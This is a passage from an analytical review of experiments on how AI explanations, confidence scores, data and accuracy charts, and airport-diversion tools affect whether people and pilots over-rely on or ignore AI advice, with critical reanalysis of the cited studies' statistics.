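Students who worked on the puzzles alone scored only 24.6%, much lower than those with any form of AI help. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups with AI support. The gap in recovery, 16.2% against 37.5%, has attracted the most attention. According to SmarterArticles, the paper's first version, *The Persuasion Paradox*, argued that fluent explanations systematically increase confidence and reliance. In August 2026, Cohen and colleagues changed the title and dropped the language of persuasion. In the revised paper, recovery did not differ significantly across the four groups (p = 0.055).

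With 20 students in each group and four wrong AI answers per student, the two figures correspond to 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. That is a large difference if it is real, but it may not be due to the explanations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the answers for the group with written explanations, while DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles, produced them for the group with probabilities. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's. The probabilities also covered all eight options, so a student who doubted the AI's first choice could see its second, whereas the written explanations defended only the first.

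The students also seem to have underused the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accepting the AI's answer whenever its top two probabilities were far apart, and keeping the student's answer otherwise, would have scored 69.5%, nine percentage points more than the students achieved. They devised this rule after seeing the data, so the result indicates how much the probabilities could help, but the gain might be smaller in a new experiment.

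On the LSAT questions, the language model's explanations clearly helped. The group that saw them was significantly more accurate than each of the others and was the only one to beat the AI's own accuracy of 60%. About 16 points of its 24-point advantage over the answer-only group came from accepting right answers more often, and the other eight came from correcting wrong ones. Recovery and agreement both rose, which persuasion alone would not produce. Still, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. The paper also gives the same test statistic for recovery and accuracy (H = 22.30), and one of the two is probably a copying error. The evidence for better recovery is therefore less secure than the evidence for better accuracy.

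Showing the AI's probabilities led to the highest accuracy on the puzzles but the lowest on the LSAT. On the puzzles, the AI often spread its probability over several options, while on the LSAT it was frequently very confident in wrong answers. A confidence score is useful only if it drops when the AI is wrong, and a designer can test this on past cases before showing the score to anyone.

### Rejecting promising ideas

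The innovation-challenge experiment is closer to real work than puzzles are. Jacqueline Lane of Harvard Business School and her colleagues ran it with MIT Solve, which holds contests for projects with a social purpose. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 challenge on health equity. One group worked without AI, a second saw GPT-4's verdict on whether each entry should pass, and a third saw the verdict with a written rationale.

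Seeing the AI's verdict alone improved people's decisions, but seeing it with a rationale did not, according to Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026). People given a rationale were especially ready to follow advice to reject an entry, and they rejected more entries that an expert panel thought should advance. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that they also let through fewer weak entries. It reports about 75% agreement with the AI in both groups that saw its verdicts, compared with 54% among people who did not see them. The rationale therefore had little effect on how often people followed the AI overall, and mainly changed which recommendations they followed.

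When people demand more before accepting anything, they pass fewer weak entries but also reject more good ones, which is a drawback when the aim is to find unusual ideas. Benk and Miller found that explanations shifted this kind of threshold too, though in their word task the shift made people readier to accept. In both experiments, explanations seem to have changed how readily people accepted something without helping them tell good cases from bad.

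The result should be treated with caution. "Correct" here means matching the judgment of four experts, who may have missed good ideas. The researchers' account has also changed. An early version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), presented the rationales favourably in its title, and later in 2025 the researchers still reported that both AI groups outperformed people working alone. The newer analysis may well be better, but the conclusion has changed so much with the same 48 entries that it needs replication. The warning in the newer analysis resembles that of a *Nature Medicine* study of physicians and laypeople, which DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports.

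### Abandoning correct answers

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations can both protect people from bad advice and make them more vulnerable to it. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of 12 cars cost more or less than $15,000. They made a first judgment, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their minds. About half also saw SHAP values for the car's features. The AI was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers tampered with some of its input data so that it was wrong half the time.

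In 12 decisions, participants averaged 1.0 "negative consultations", in which a person abandons a correct judgment for wrong advice, and 0.6 "positive consultations", in which a person corrects a wrong judgment by following right advice. They would have done slightly better by ignoring the AI, which is unsurprising because its advice was no more accurate than chance.

Participants then filled in questionnaires, and the researchers fitted a statistical model to the answers. People who saw explanations found the AI more transparent. Greater perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer negative consultations (−0.255). It was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger feeling that the AI was responsible for the outcome, both of which were associated with more negative consultations (+0.428 together). The sum is +0.173, a small overall increase in harm.

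This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment gives only weak evidence for it. The researchers randomly assigned explanations, but not trust, perceived transparency or feelings of responsibility. Because participants answered the questionnaires after the task, the causation may run the other way. Someone who has repeatedly followed the AI's recommendations may then say that it was competent and responsible for the result.

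The randomised comparison is more informative, but it provides little evidence of an effect. The correlation between seeing explanations and negative consultations was 0.105. Combined with the published averages and spreads, this implies about 1.14 negative consultations per person with explanations and 0.85 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.14). For positive consultations, the correlation was only 0.039. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that SHAP explanations made people abandon more correct answers, though it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

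Matschak and colleagues also stress that trust and responsibility predicted negative consultations but not positive ones. However, the total effect of perceived transparency was almost the same for both, at 0.173 and 0.174. People who found the AI transparent changed their minds more often in both directions, much like the people who received explanations from Bansal and colleagues.

Matschak and colleagues recommend several safeguards, including requiring people to record an independent judgment before they see the AI's explanation. Participants in their study made such a judgment first and still abandoned about one correct answer each.

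### Pooled results

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, find little average benefit from explanations. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) found that people given an AI's predictions and explanations outperformed people working alone, but found no effect from adding explanations to the predictions. If a study compares explained advice only with no advice, the benefit of the advice can therefore be mistaken for a benefit of the explanation.

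*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, each expressed as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. People working with an AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations from the AI made no significant difference to the second result.

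The first comparison is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI, and the second to one deciding whether doctors should be able to overrule the AI. Schemmer and colleagues provide more relevant evidence on whether to include explanations, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments with explanations to experiments without them, and those experiments can differ in many other ways.

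Both analyses predate most experiments on rationales written by language models. An average effect near zero can also result from benefits in some tasks and harm in others, and the LSAT and contest results suggest that it does here. The quality of the underlying studies is another concern. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024) examined 46 studies of how people use predictions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to identify the best decision even in principle. If participants can't know how much they should rely on an AI, it is hard to say that an explanation made them rely on it irrationally.

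### Does an explanation help when people can check the answer?

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that this record is mixed because an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer. An accurate description of the AI's reasoning isn't enough by itself, and in many tasks no explanation would make the answer easy to verify.

Much of the evidence fits this account, especially the maze experiments, in which researchers varied the effort of using an explanation and overreliance changed as predicted. Readers can't verify that a review is positive overall from highlighted words alone. Bansal and colleagues describe a review that starts positively and ends negatively, where a reader could easily stop at the highlighted opening sentence. SHAP values may show that a car's mileage lowered the AI's estimate, but not whether the car costs more than $15,000.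 A proposal for a health project has no answer to check against, however good the rationale. The Mars explanations allowed a check because they named charts that were on the screen, and people who received them did better.

The contrast between the LSAT and the visual puzzles also seems to fit. A reader who is told that an argument confuses correlation with cause can check this against the passage. Cohen and colleagues suggest that verbal explanations of visual patterns are harder to use because people have to translate them back into shapes. But they changed the task, the AI model and the style of explanation together, and they say they can't isolate the effect of any one change.

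On the LSAT questions, people scored 55.5% with the expert explanations and 72.5% with the language model's, even though both were in words and could be compared with the passage just as easily. Bansal and colleagues also used written LSAT explanations and found no benefit over showing the AI's confidence. They had written a supporting argument for each wrong option in the same tone and at the same length as the explanations of right ones, with a maximum of two sentences. Perhaps a longer explanation shows more steps that can turn out to be false, while a short one has room only for assertions. Neither experiment tested this, but researchers could easily do so by asking a model for long and short explanations of the same answers.

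Explanations can also help by complementing information that only the operator has, which the account doesn't obviously cover. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied people who used an AI's predictions of whether borrowers would default, and in one experiment explanations improved decisions in this way. Someone who knows that a borrower has just found a job can make better use of a prediction if they know whether the AI has already taken the job into account. The explanation then shows them how to adjust the prediction, but doesn't verify it. Participants undervalued these explanations even though they improved accuracy, so an operator who can choose whether to open an explanation may skip a useful one.

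Another weakness of the verifiability account is that researchers usually decide whether an explanation was checkable after they know whether it helped. A puzzle rationale might say that each row adds one shape, which anyone can check by counting. If such rationales don't help, a defender can say that counting was too much work. That may be true, but if checkability is judged afterward, the account can fit any result and so can't be tested. A fairer test would measure checkability first. Researchers could show one group explanations for right and wrong answers and record how quickly and accurately people identify the right ones, compared with solving the problems unaided. They could then predict which explanations will improve a second group's decisions. A designer could run the same check on a few dozen past cases, including some of the recommender's known mistakes, before showing its explanations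 to operators.

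## Laboratory experiments on evidence, data summaries and error records

Operators can also check a recommendation against things other than the system's reasons. Researchers often call all of these "context". Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, use "contextual information" for anything beyond the AI's bare prediction, which includes explanations. A designer needs finer distinctions. For the Mars commander, four kinds of information would look like this:

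| Kind of information | What the commander would see |
|---|---|
| The material the AI used | Today's satellite, storm and entry-angle readings |
| Facts about the task domain | How often past landings failed in storms |
| Facts only the operator has | A failed parachute test that nobody entered in the computer |
| The AI's record on similar cases | How often the computer was right in past storms |

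The Mars experiments tested the readings. The computer's record would add what those readings lack, which is knowledge of where the computer fails.

### Reading the sources behind a verdict

In *Show me the evidence*, 208 people recruited online played fact-checkers deciding whether to rely on a language model's verdicts. Each saw eight real claims, such as one that a windmill never generates as much energy as it takes to build. For each claim, the model gave a verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and the researchers chose the claims so that high certainty was no more common for right verdicts than for wrong ones.

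All participants could open the two documents behind each verdict with a click. One group saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the certainty, which pointed out where the documents agreed or conflicted. A third group saw a sentence that only repeated the verdict and the percentage. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research.

| Explanation | Used the AI when it was right | Used the AI when it was wrong | Opened every document |
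|---|---|---|---|
| Of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |

Participants never gave their own verdict, so the closest measure of accuracy is the share of choices in which they used a correct prediction or declined a wrong one. That share was between 68% and 70% in all three groups, compared with 50% for someone who always used the AI's predictions. The explanations did not significantly change how often participants used the predictions (p = 0.16).

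Participants said they had based 68% of their decisions on the documents, 52% on the explanation and 31% on the AI's certainty (they could name more than one source per decision). Only three of the 208 participants never opened a document.

The researchers conclude that access to the documents "enabled participants to evaluate AI content successfully". Their experiment didn't test this, because no group had to work without the documents, but it does offer some indirect support. People in the group without explanations used right predictions twice as often as wrong ones, and the certainty percentage can't have helped them tell the two apart. They must have relied on the documents or on what they already knew or found plausible. They cited their own knowledge in only a quarter of decisions, so the documents probably account for most of the difference. It is unknown how much worse people would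 have done without them.

The experiment tested whether explanations replace reading. People with an explanation were much less likely to open all the documents, yet their decisions were about as good as those of people without one. Perhaps the explanations summarised the documents well enough, or the second document rarely added anything. Some participants used the explanation and the documents together, and doubted the AI when the two didn't match. A designer could reasonably offer both, though a short explanation of a long document would leave more room for selective quotation than these materials did.

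Putting the documents on the same screen may also matter. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, an AI's answers came with links to websites, and people clicked on a source only 22% to 28% of the time. The tasks also differed, so the extra click may not explain the whole difference.

The pilot sessions suggest a limit to this kind of support, because an operator who has the source material and enough time may not need the recommendation at all. That is fine for accuracy but defeats the purpose if the system is meant to save work. When the researchers first asked people whether each claim was true or false, with no time limit, people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. To get them to engage with the AI, the researchers changed the question and limited them to five minutes per claim.

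The researchers also removed the names of the sources so that people's opinions of particular outlets would not affect the results. Participants complained about this and looked for other signs of credibility. Some gave more weight to documents that contained statistics, although statistics from an unnamed source are no more reliable than text from one.

People who trusted the AI more also used its predictions more (r = 0.43) and relied on the documents less (r = −0.29). The paper reports negative correlations between trust and agreement with the AI within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). These are very unlikely to be right, because the groups barely differed in average trust or agreement and so should show roughly the same positive correlation as the whole sample. Their average is −0.29, which matches the overall correlation between trust and reliance on the documents,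 so they probably describe use of the documents instead.

### Data summaries and accuracy by attribute

Spitzer and colleagues studied delegation, in which a person decides whether to hand a case to the AI before seeing its answer. For each of twelve Americans, their 240 participants read four facts (age, education, occupation and weekly working hours) and decided whether they or the AI should judge if that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants then classified all twelve people themselves, so the researchers could score delegated cases by the AI's answer and the rest by the participant's.

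One group could open bar charts of the data, showing, for instance, the share of people with a master's degree who earned more than $50,000. Another could open charts of the AI's accuracy, showing, for instance, how often it was right about people with a master's degree. A third group had both sets of charts, and a fourth had neither. The differences below are relative to the fourth group.

| Charts | Team accuracy | Cases delegated, out of 12 |
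|---|---|---|
| Data | +1.7 points | 0.9 fewer |
| AI accuracy | +2.5 points | 1.0 more |
| Both | +7.2 points | 0.7 more |

Only the 7.2-point gain was significant (p = 0.003), and people with both sets of charts also did significantly better than people with either set alone. The gain amounts to a little under one extra correct case in twelve. People with only the accuracy charts delegated slightly more than those with both sets but gained much less, so more delegation alone doesn't explain the gain.

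The effect on delegation is less certain than it looks in the table. People with the data charts delegated 1.8 fewer cases than people with the accuracy charts (p = 0.01), but neither group differed significantly from the people with no charts. In a further analysis that controlled for participants' ratings of themselves, the AI and the difficulty, the accuracy charts raised delegation (p = 0.03) and the data charts lowered it, though the latter effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.055).

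Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the charts work only together because delegating well requires people to compare their own chance of being right with the AI's. Suppose the AI is right about 75% of people with a bachelor's degree. That number doesn't help someone who can't estimate their own chance of being right. If the data charts show that 90% of people in a certain occupation earn more than $50,000, the participant can keep those cases and beat the AI. With only the data charts, they know which cases look easy but not whether the AI is also likely to get them right.

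This account is sensible, and it resembles the theoretical case in which the commander needs to know both the weather and the computer's weakness. The charts made people better at deciding when to keep a case. But the AI was better than the participants at this task, and no group's team score exceeded what the AI achieved alone, so on average, handing every case to the AI would have worked at least as well.

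To find out how the charts affected team results, the researchers used a mediation analysis, which separates the part of a treatment's effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. Participants rated how well suited they and the AI were to each case before deciding whether to delegate it, and rated its difficulty later, when they classified it. For each rating, the analysis multiplies the change caused by the charts by the strength of the link between that rating and a correct team result. The effects are in log-odds, where zero means no effect.

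People with both sets of charts rated the AI 7 points higher out of 100, which accounts for an effect of 0.06. Perceived difficulty fell by 4 points, which accounts for another 0.04. Most of the benefit, the remaining 0.27, came from something other than these ratings.

Spitzer and colleagues seem to misreport one effect of the data charts alone. The charts raised people's ratings of themselves by 4 points, and the paper gives the resulting effect on team results as +0.06 and treats it as a benefit. But people who rated themselves higher had worse team results (−1.31), so the product of these two effects must be negative. The reported confidence interval, from −0.09 to −0.02, is also negative. The charts apparently made people surer of their own judgment, which lowered accuracy, perhaps because they kept cases that the AI would have got right. The charts also raised the AI's rating and made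 cases seem easier, each contributing about +0.04. These effects largely cancel out, which fits the finding that data charts alone did not improve performance.

As with the questionnaires in the car-price experiment, nobody randomised these ratings, so their links to team results may not be causal.

### Telling people where the AI fails

In *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), Gurney, Behzad and colleagues advise on AI for physicians and also favour a record on similar cases, drawing on an experiment with 272 people. According to their abstract, stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve decisions, but information about its performance on similar past cases did, and was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), the original report of the experiment, supports the claim about overall accuracy better than the other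 two.

Members of the public judged whether Californians earned more than $80,000. Each participant did 10 practice cases and 40 scored ones, and learned after every answer whether it was right. The AI was right in 80% of cases.

Behzad and colleagues produced the record by training a second model, a decision tree, to separate the AI's correct predictions from its mistakes. The tree applied a series of tests to each person's data and grouped people with the same results. The screen showed the percentage of the person's group for which the AI had been right, for example "82.5%". Predicting an AI's mistakes is difficult, and the tree was only 66% accurate.

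| What participants had | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer and a statement that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer, the overall accuracy and the record on similar cases | 81.5% |

Gurney and colleagues say they compared "five ways of communicating an AI's performance", but one group had no AI and another saw only the AI's answers. Their abstract omits the result for confidence scores, which did slightly better than the record.

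Behzad and colleagues found that the groups with confidence scores and with the record did significantly better than the group with no AI. But that comparison was not randomised, because they collected the no-AI group's data in a separate batch, and it mixes the value of the record with the value of having an AI at all. Comparing these groups with people who saw only the AI's answer is fairer. Given the published spread of scores, a difference between two groups has to be at least about 3.4 points to be distinguishable from chance. The gain was 3.5 points with confidence scores, but only 2.5 with the record. Spitzer and colleagues' accuracy charts alone also produced a gain of 2.5 points. A small benefit is plausible, but neither experiment establishes it.

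The effect on reliance is clearer. The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that four had a low score, a useful warning, and four had a high score, which was misleading. The table shows the odds that people followed the AI, relative to people who saw only its answer. A value above 1 means they followed it more often.

| Added information | AI right | AI wrong, low score | AI wrong, high score |
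|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 2.06 | 0.61 | 2.79 |
| Record on similar cases | 2.23 | 0.55 | 1.88 |

People used both kinds of score roughly as intended, following the AI more when the score was high and less when it was low. This helped them in every situation except where the score was misleading and increased overreliance. When the AI was wrong but confident, people with the record made more mistakes than people without it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Gurney and colleagues that the record was especially valuable in those cases. The record did less damage than the confidence score, but the difference was not significant.

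The finding about overall accuracy is easier to believe. Participants who knew the AI was 80% accurate followed it somewhat more, by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. All groups also had ten practice cases with feedback, which was enough for the other groups to roughly estimate the AI's accuracy.

Gurney and colleagues also suggest that calibration develops "through exposure rather than explanation", because people made better decisions with the AI without reporting that they understood it better. The experiment can't support this, since everyone had the same exposure and nobody received an explanation of the AI's reasons. It shows only that people can use a number without feeling that they understand the system behind it.

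The quality of the record matters more to a designer than its format. An organisation could count how many of its recommender's past mistakes the record would have flagged. If the record flagged only half, as in this experiment, operators who relied on it would catch some errors but accept others more readily than before.

### Facts the AI does not have

In the experiments so far, the people and the AI had the same or nearly the same facts about each case. In many jobs, though, the operator knows something that the system doesn't, which researchers call information asymmetry. For example, a social worker may have met the family, or a valuer may have walked through the house.

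Spitzer and colleagues describe two earlier lines of work on people and AI having access to different information. Hemmer and colleagues called this information asymmetry and showed, in a study of house prices, that it affects how people and AI work together. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues studied "unobservables", relevant facts unavailable to the AI, and found that access to them can change how people interact with the AI. In a study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists diagnosed better with contextual information but not with AI predictions.

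Such results need separate treatment, as an invented example shows. An AI predicts from size and location whether a house will sell for more than $300,000, and is right about 80 houses in 100. Ten of its 20 mistakes involve houses whose damage shows in photographs but not in its data. A valuer sees the photographs, rejects the prediction for those ten houses and accepts all the others. Joint performance rises from 80% to 90%, and acceptance of wrong advice falls from 100% to 50%.

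The valuer has learned nothing about how the AI handles size and location and accepts all ten of its other mistakes, although the result looks like much better calibration. If someone added the damage to the AI's data, the valuer's advantage would disappear.

Private information may still be the best reason to keep a person in charge of a decision, because even a system that reasons well can't correct for a fact it doesn't have. As in Chan's loan experiment, the operator also needs to know which facts the recommender used, and a plain list of inputs might be enough. An experiment to measure the benefit would need a group with the photographs and no AI, since the photographs alone might account for all of it.

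### One game, two kinds of support

In *A Quantitative Investigation into the Design Trade-offs in Decision Support Systems*, Schaffer (2016) used a game called the Diner's Dilemma to run separate experiments on information about the situation and on explanations of advice. The work therefore doesn't directly compare the two, but the later experiment shows how people behave when they can already see everything.

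In the game, three diners eat out repeatedly and split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap hot dog or an expensive lobster. On any one night, a diner gains by ordering lobster, whatever the others order, but if all three order it, they are all worse off. The participant plays with two simulated diners, who usually copy the participant's previous order but sometimes don't. The participant's best choice depends on how often they copy it.

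Schaffer, Humann and colleagues, in *Quantitative Modeling of Dynamic Human-Agent Cognition*, report results from 529 people who each played 173 rounds. When a participant moved the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru, it recommended a dish. Every participant could see all the information the Guru used, which was the past orders and how often the other diners had returned a favour. The researchers varied whether the Guru showed a bar graph of the points to expect from each dish, whether participants had to enter their own estimates of the other diners' behaviour, and how much added random error the Guru's calculations included.

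Participants could see the full situation but made the best choice in only 59% of rounds. The Guru made it in 78% of rounds without added error and in 60% with the most error, so a participant who always followed even the worst version would have done about as well as average. Yet participants took its advice in only about a third of rounds. They lost more here by ignoring good advice than by accepting bad advice, which was the main concern of the Mars experiments. Seeing the adviser's inputs did not prevent them from ignoring good advice.

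The bar graph helped people understand the Guru better and make more good choices. Schaffer and colleagues call it an explanation, but it also shows the player what each dish is worth, which is information about the task. A player could ignore the Guru's recommendation and still play better by reading the graph.

The graph seems to have worsened play when the Guru made errors. In the researchers' statistical model, explanations and errors together predicted below-average play. The researchers suspect that the graph made mistakes visible and put people off an adviser that was still at least as good as they were. The group averages do not fully fit this explanation, because the graph improved play with the smaller amount of error.

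### How much information is too much?

Researchers often warn that extra information can overload people. It may make the task feel harder or lead to worse decisions, and these effects need separate measures because they don't always occur together.

In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, people shown both the data charts and the accuracy charts reported a higher mental load than people shown neither, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The accuracy charts alone had a similar, borderline effect, and the data charts did not significantly raise the load. But the people who reported the highest load also had the best results. The researchers had tried to avoid overload by cutting the task from ten facts per person to four, so the experiment provides little evidence about a screen with fifty.

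The closest result to a positive finding comes from the Diner's Dilemma. Participants who had to both enter their own estimates and read the bar graph reported more difficulty keeping track of the game. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that explanation and control together may overload people, but their performance results don't support this. When the Guru had no added error, adding the graph to the manual version improved play, and they found no strong link between reported load and good decisions.

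They also ran an experiment on choosing films with 526 people. Being able to filter the recommendations made people more satisfied with their choices, but adding an explanation cancelled most of this benefit. People did not report higher load when they had both, although the pattern resembles overload. The researchers tested more than 80 relationships in each experiment and accepted that about one in ten of their positive findings could be false, so a single unexpected interaction may well be due to chance.

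Even a small amount of information can confuse people. In the fact-checking experiment, some participants found the explanations of certainty contradictory, because an explanation could list one reason for more confidence followed by two for less. Their decisions were no worse than those of other participants, perhaps because they could check the documents.

On the present evidence, I would not choose what to show an operator by counting items on the screen, and neither should a designer.

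An item is better judged by whether it helps the operator assess the case or tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. The largest measured gain came from providing both kinds of help together, through data charts and accuracy charts, but this result rests on one experiment with twelve cases per person. Source documents probably help when the operator can check the AI's answer against them. An overall accuracy figure helps with neither task, and a record that misses half of the AI's mistakes is a poor guide to when the AI is likely to be wrong.

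None of these experiments put people under real pressure. The fact-checkers had five minutes per claim, and the people judging incomes could choose when to open the charts. Overload seems most likely where operators have only seconds and can't choose what to look at. To test for it, researchers could keep the useful facts the same, add irrelevant ones and shorten the time allowed, then find the point at which people start to accept more wrong advice.

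## Experiments with pilots, vehicle controllers and physicians

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers. Trained operators might benefit more from either kind of support. They already know what a crosswind or a faint shadow on an X-ray means, so they can use task context that a novice would have to interpret, and they can compare an explanation with years of earlier cases. Training could also reduce this benefit if it makes them quick to dismiss software or settle on a familiar answer.

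### Reasons for a landing recommendation

The closest real counterpart to the Mars computer is NASA's Emergency Landing Planner for damaged aircraft, which finds routes to nearby runways, estimates the risk of each and ranks them for the pilot. In an earlier simulator test, many pilots preferred a long runway to a shorter one with better weather, and those who chose a worse option because the runway was longer tended to crash. Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) suggested in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* that the pilots might have chosen differently if the display had made the risk clearer.

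They gave 12 airline pilots six emergencies around Denver, presented on slides. In each one, the pilot ranked five possible landings, which the planner had generated but the screen listed in random order. Every pilot worked through two emergencies with each of three displays:

- **Facts:** the weather, the runway, the airport's facilities and a map of the route.
- **Facts and risk:** the same, plus the planner's estimate of the chance of landing at the first attempt, such as 34%.
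- **Facts, risk and reasons:** the same again, plus a rating of the route, the approach and the runway, each with a short reason, such as a crosswind too high for a safe landing.

All the pilots therefore had task context throughout, and the experiment measured what an evaluation and an explanation add to it. The pilot and the planner had the same relevant information in half of the emergencies, while in the other half the pilot had information that the planner lacked, for instance that a passenger was ill and needed a hospital.

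The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, and how closely they matched a consensus ranking that the researchers compiled from all the pilots' answers. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Facts | Facts and risk | Facts, risk and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
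| With the planner, pilot knows more | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| With the pilots' consensus, pilot knows more | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

When the planner had all the relevant facts, pilots agreed with it more once they saw its risk estimate, and showing its reasons did not increase agreement further. When the planner lacked a fact, pilots should have departed from its ranking, and they mostly did with the first two displays. When they also saw the reasons, they agreed more with the planner and less with other pilots. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing.

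None of these changes was statistically significant, and the pilots saw different emergencies with different displays, which could also explain the pattern. The consensus is also a weak standard, because it includes each pilot's own ranking. Still, the possible harm is the one Bansal and colleagues found with crowd workers, who accepted more advice, both correct and incorrect, when it came with an explanation.

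The pilots trusted the planner significantly more when they saw the reasons than when they saw the facts alone, and all 12 preferred the display with reasons. The researchers conclude that sharing the system's logic helps operators place "appropriate trust" in it. But trust is appropriate only if it is higher when the planner is right, and the researchers measured trust once for each pair of emergencies. The planner could have all the facts in only one emergency of a pair, so the questionnaire can't show whether pilots trusted it more in that one.

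Later research on emergency descents, published in 2016, tried to help pilots quickly evaluate an automated descent plan. Some versions of the procedure gave the rationale for critical actions or marked actions that had to be done in a fixed order. The rationale improved some aspects of the pilots' reasoning about the plan. Researchers in this field call such information "procedure context", but it is closer to an explanation in the terms used for the Mars task, because it gives the reasons for the plan's steps rather than describing conditions outside the aircraft.

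### Pilots and a fact missing from the screen

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, instead tested a way to help pilots assess their surroundings before anything went wrong. Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines, with a median of 2,500 flight hours, each flew three scenarios alone in a desktop flight simulator. A tablet helped them choose where to divert, meaning where to land instead of the planned destination.

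Eight pilots used each version of the tablet:

| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Nothing | A map and a table of airports, with weather, runways, flying time and fuel |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The same table in the system's preferred order, with up to three airports recommended and problems highlighted |
| Continuous support | The table, with possible problems highlighted | The table, with highlights adjusted to the emergency |
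| Both | The table, with possible problems highlighted | Recommendations and highlights |

The recommendations came from a hand-tuned weighted sum of scores for each criterion. This was not machine learning, but it used so many criteria that a pilot could hardly work out why one airport ranked first. Pilots could edit the criteria and see how the recommendations changed.

In the first two scenarios, the version barely affected which airport the pilots chose. After an engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, 31 chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI. The researchers had expected many to resist that recommendation, because four other pilots had said beforehand that they would rather fly to Faro or back to Tenerife. Even professionals can mispredict what their colleagues will do, which makes it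 hard to define a correct answer in tasks like this.

In the third scenario, Hamburg airport had closed, and the system recommended nearby Hanover, as many pilots would. But every other flight to Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The system did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told pilots that it ignored anything not shown in the table. They counted a pilot as overreliant if the pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic.

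| | Facts only | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Avoided Hanover because of traffic | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The increase from one pilot to six is significant on the researchers' one-sided test (p = 0.02). They don't test recommendations against the other two AI versions, but applying the same test to their counts gives p-values of about 0.30 for the comparison with continuous support and 0.16 for the comparison with both. So there is fair evidence that recommendations drew pilots towards Hanover, but little evidence that continuous support protected them.

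The second row weakens the result further. Two pilots with only the facts avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, not because they had thought of traffic. Five pilots with only the facts did think of traffic, compared with two who were given recommendations, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). Each pilot also faced the trap only once, so one unusual pilot changes a group's rate by 12.5 percentage points.

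The highlights may have contributed to the errors. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, and the system marked this in red. Pilots who saw only the facts dismissed it as unimportant. Several who used an AI version agreed that it was unimportant but found the red hard to ignore, and one said this was why he had looked at Hanover. The same highlights, with identical colours and content, served as an explanation in one version and as a guide to the situation in another. In both, they also marked some facts as causes for concern, and in this case the marking was misleading.

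Plain facts did best in this scenario, even though traffic appeared on nobody's screen. Pilots had to think of it themselves, and they seem to have done so more readily when nothing on the screen suggested an answer. In the Mars experiments, by contrast, the weather display showed the condition in which the computer failed. A designer who knows that a system ignores traffic could display "traffic not considered" beside every recommendation. The general warning before the scenarios was evidently not enough for six of the eight pilots who saw recommendations.

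### Speed, and what the pilots asked for

After the engine failure, pilots decided sooner with the AI versions than with the facts alone, by about 85 seconds with recommendations (borderline, p = 0.066), 99 seconds with continuous support and 119 seconds with both. In the heart attack scenario, pilots who had both decided 82 seconds sooner than those who had only recommendations, also a borderline difference (p = 0.073). The airport closure was not urgent, and decision times did not differ between versions.

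Zhang and colleagues started timing when the pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode. By then, pilots with continuous support had already studied the airports, and some had prepared a plan. These pilots had done some of the work earlier rather than avoiding it, which is a real advantage in a cockpit because there is time to prepare during normal flight and little to spare in an emergency. However, the preparation could easily lose its value. The aircraft kept moving during the several minutes it took to secure the failed engine, and plans for an urgent landing were no use when the destination closed but landing was not urgent.

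In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said that the most valuable feature was having so much information in one place. Six also found it overwhelming, and 14 said the highlights helped them spot problems quickly. Seventeen pilots wanted recommendations, while 11 found them unhelpful or rejected them.

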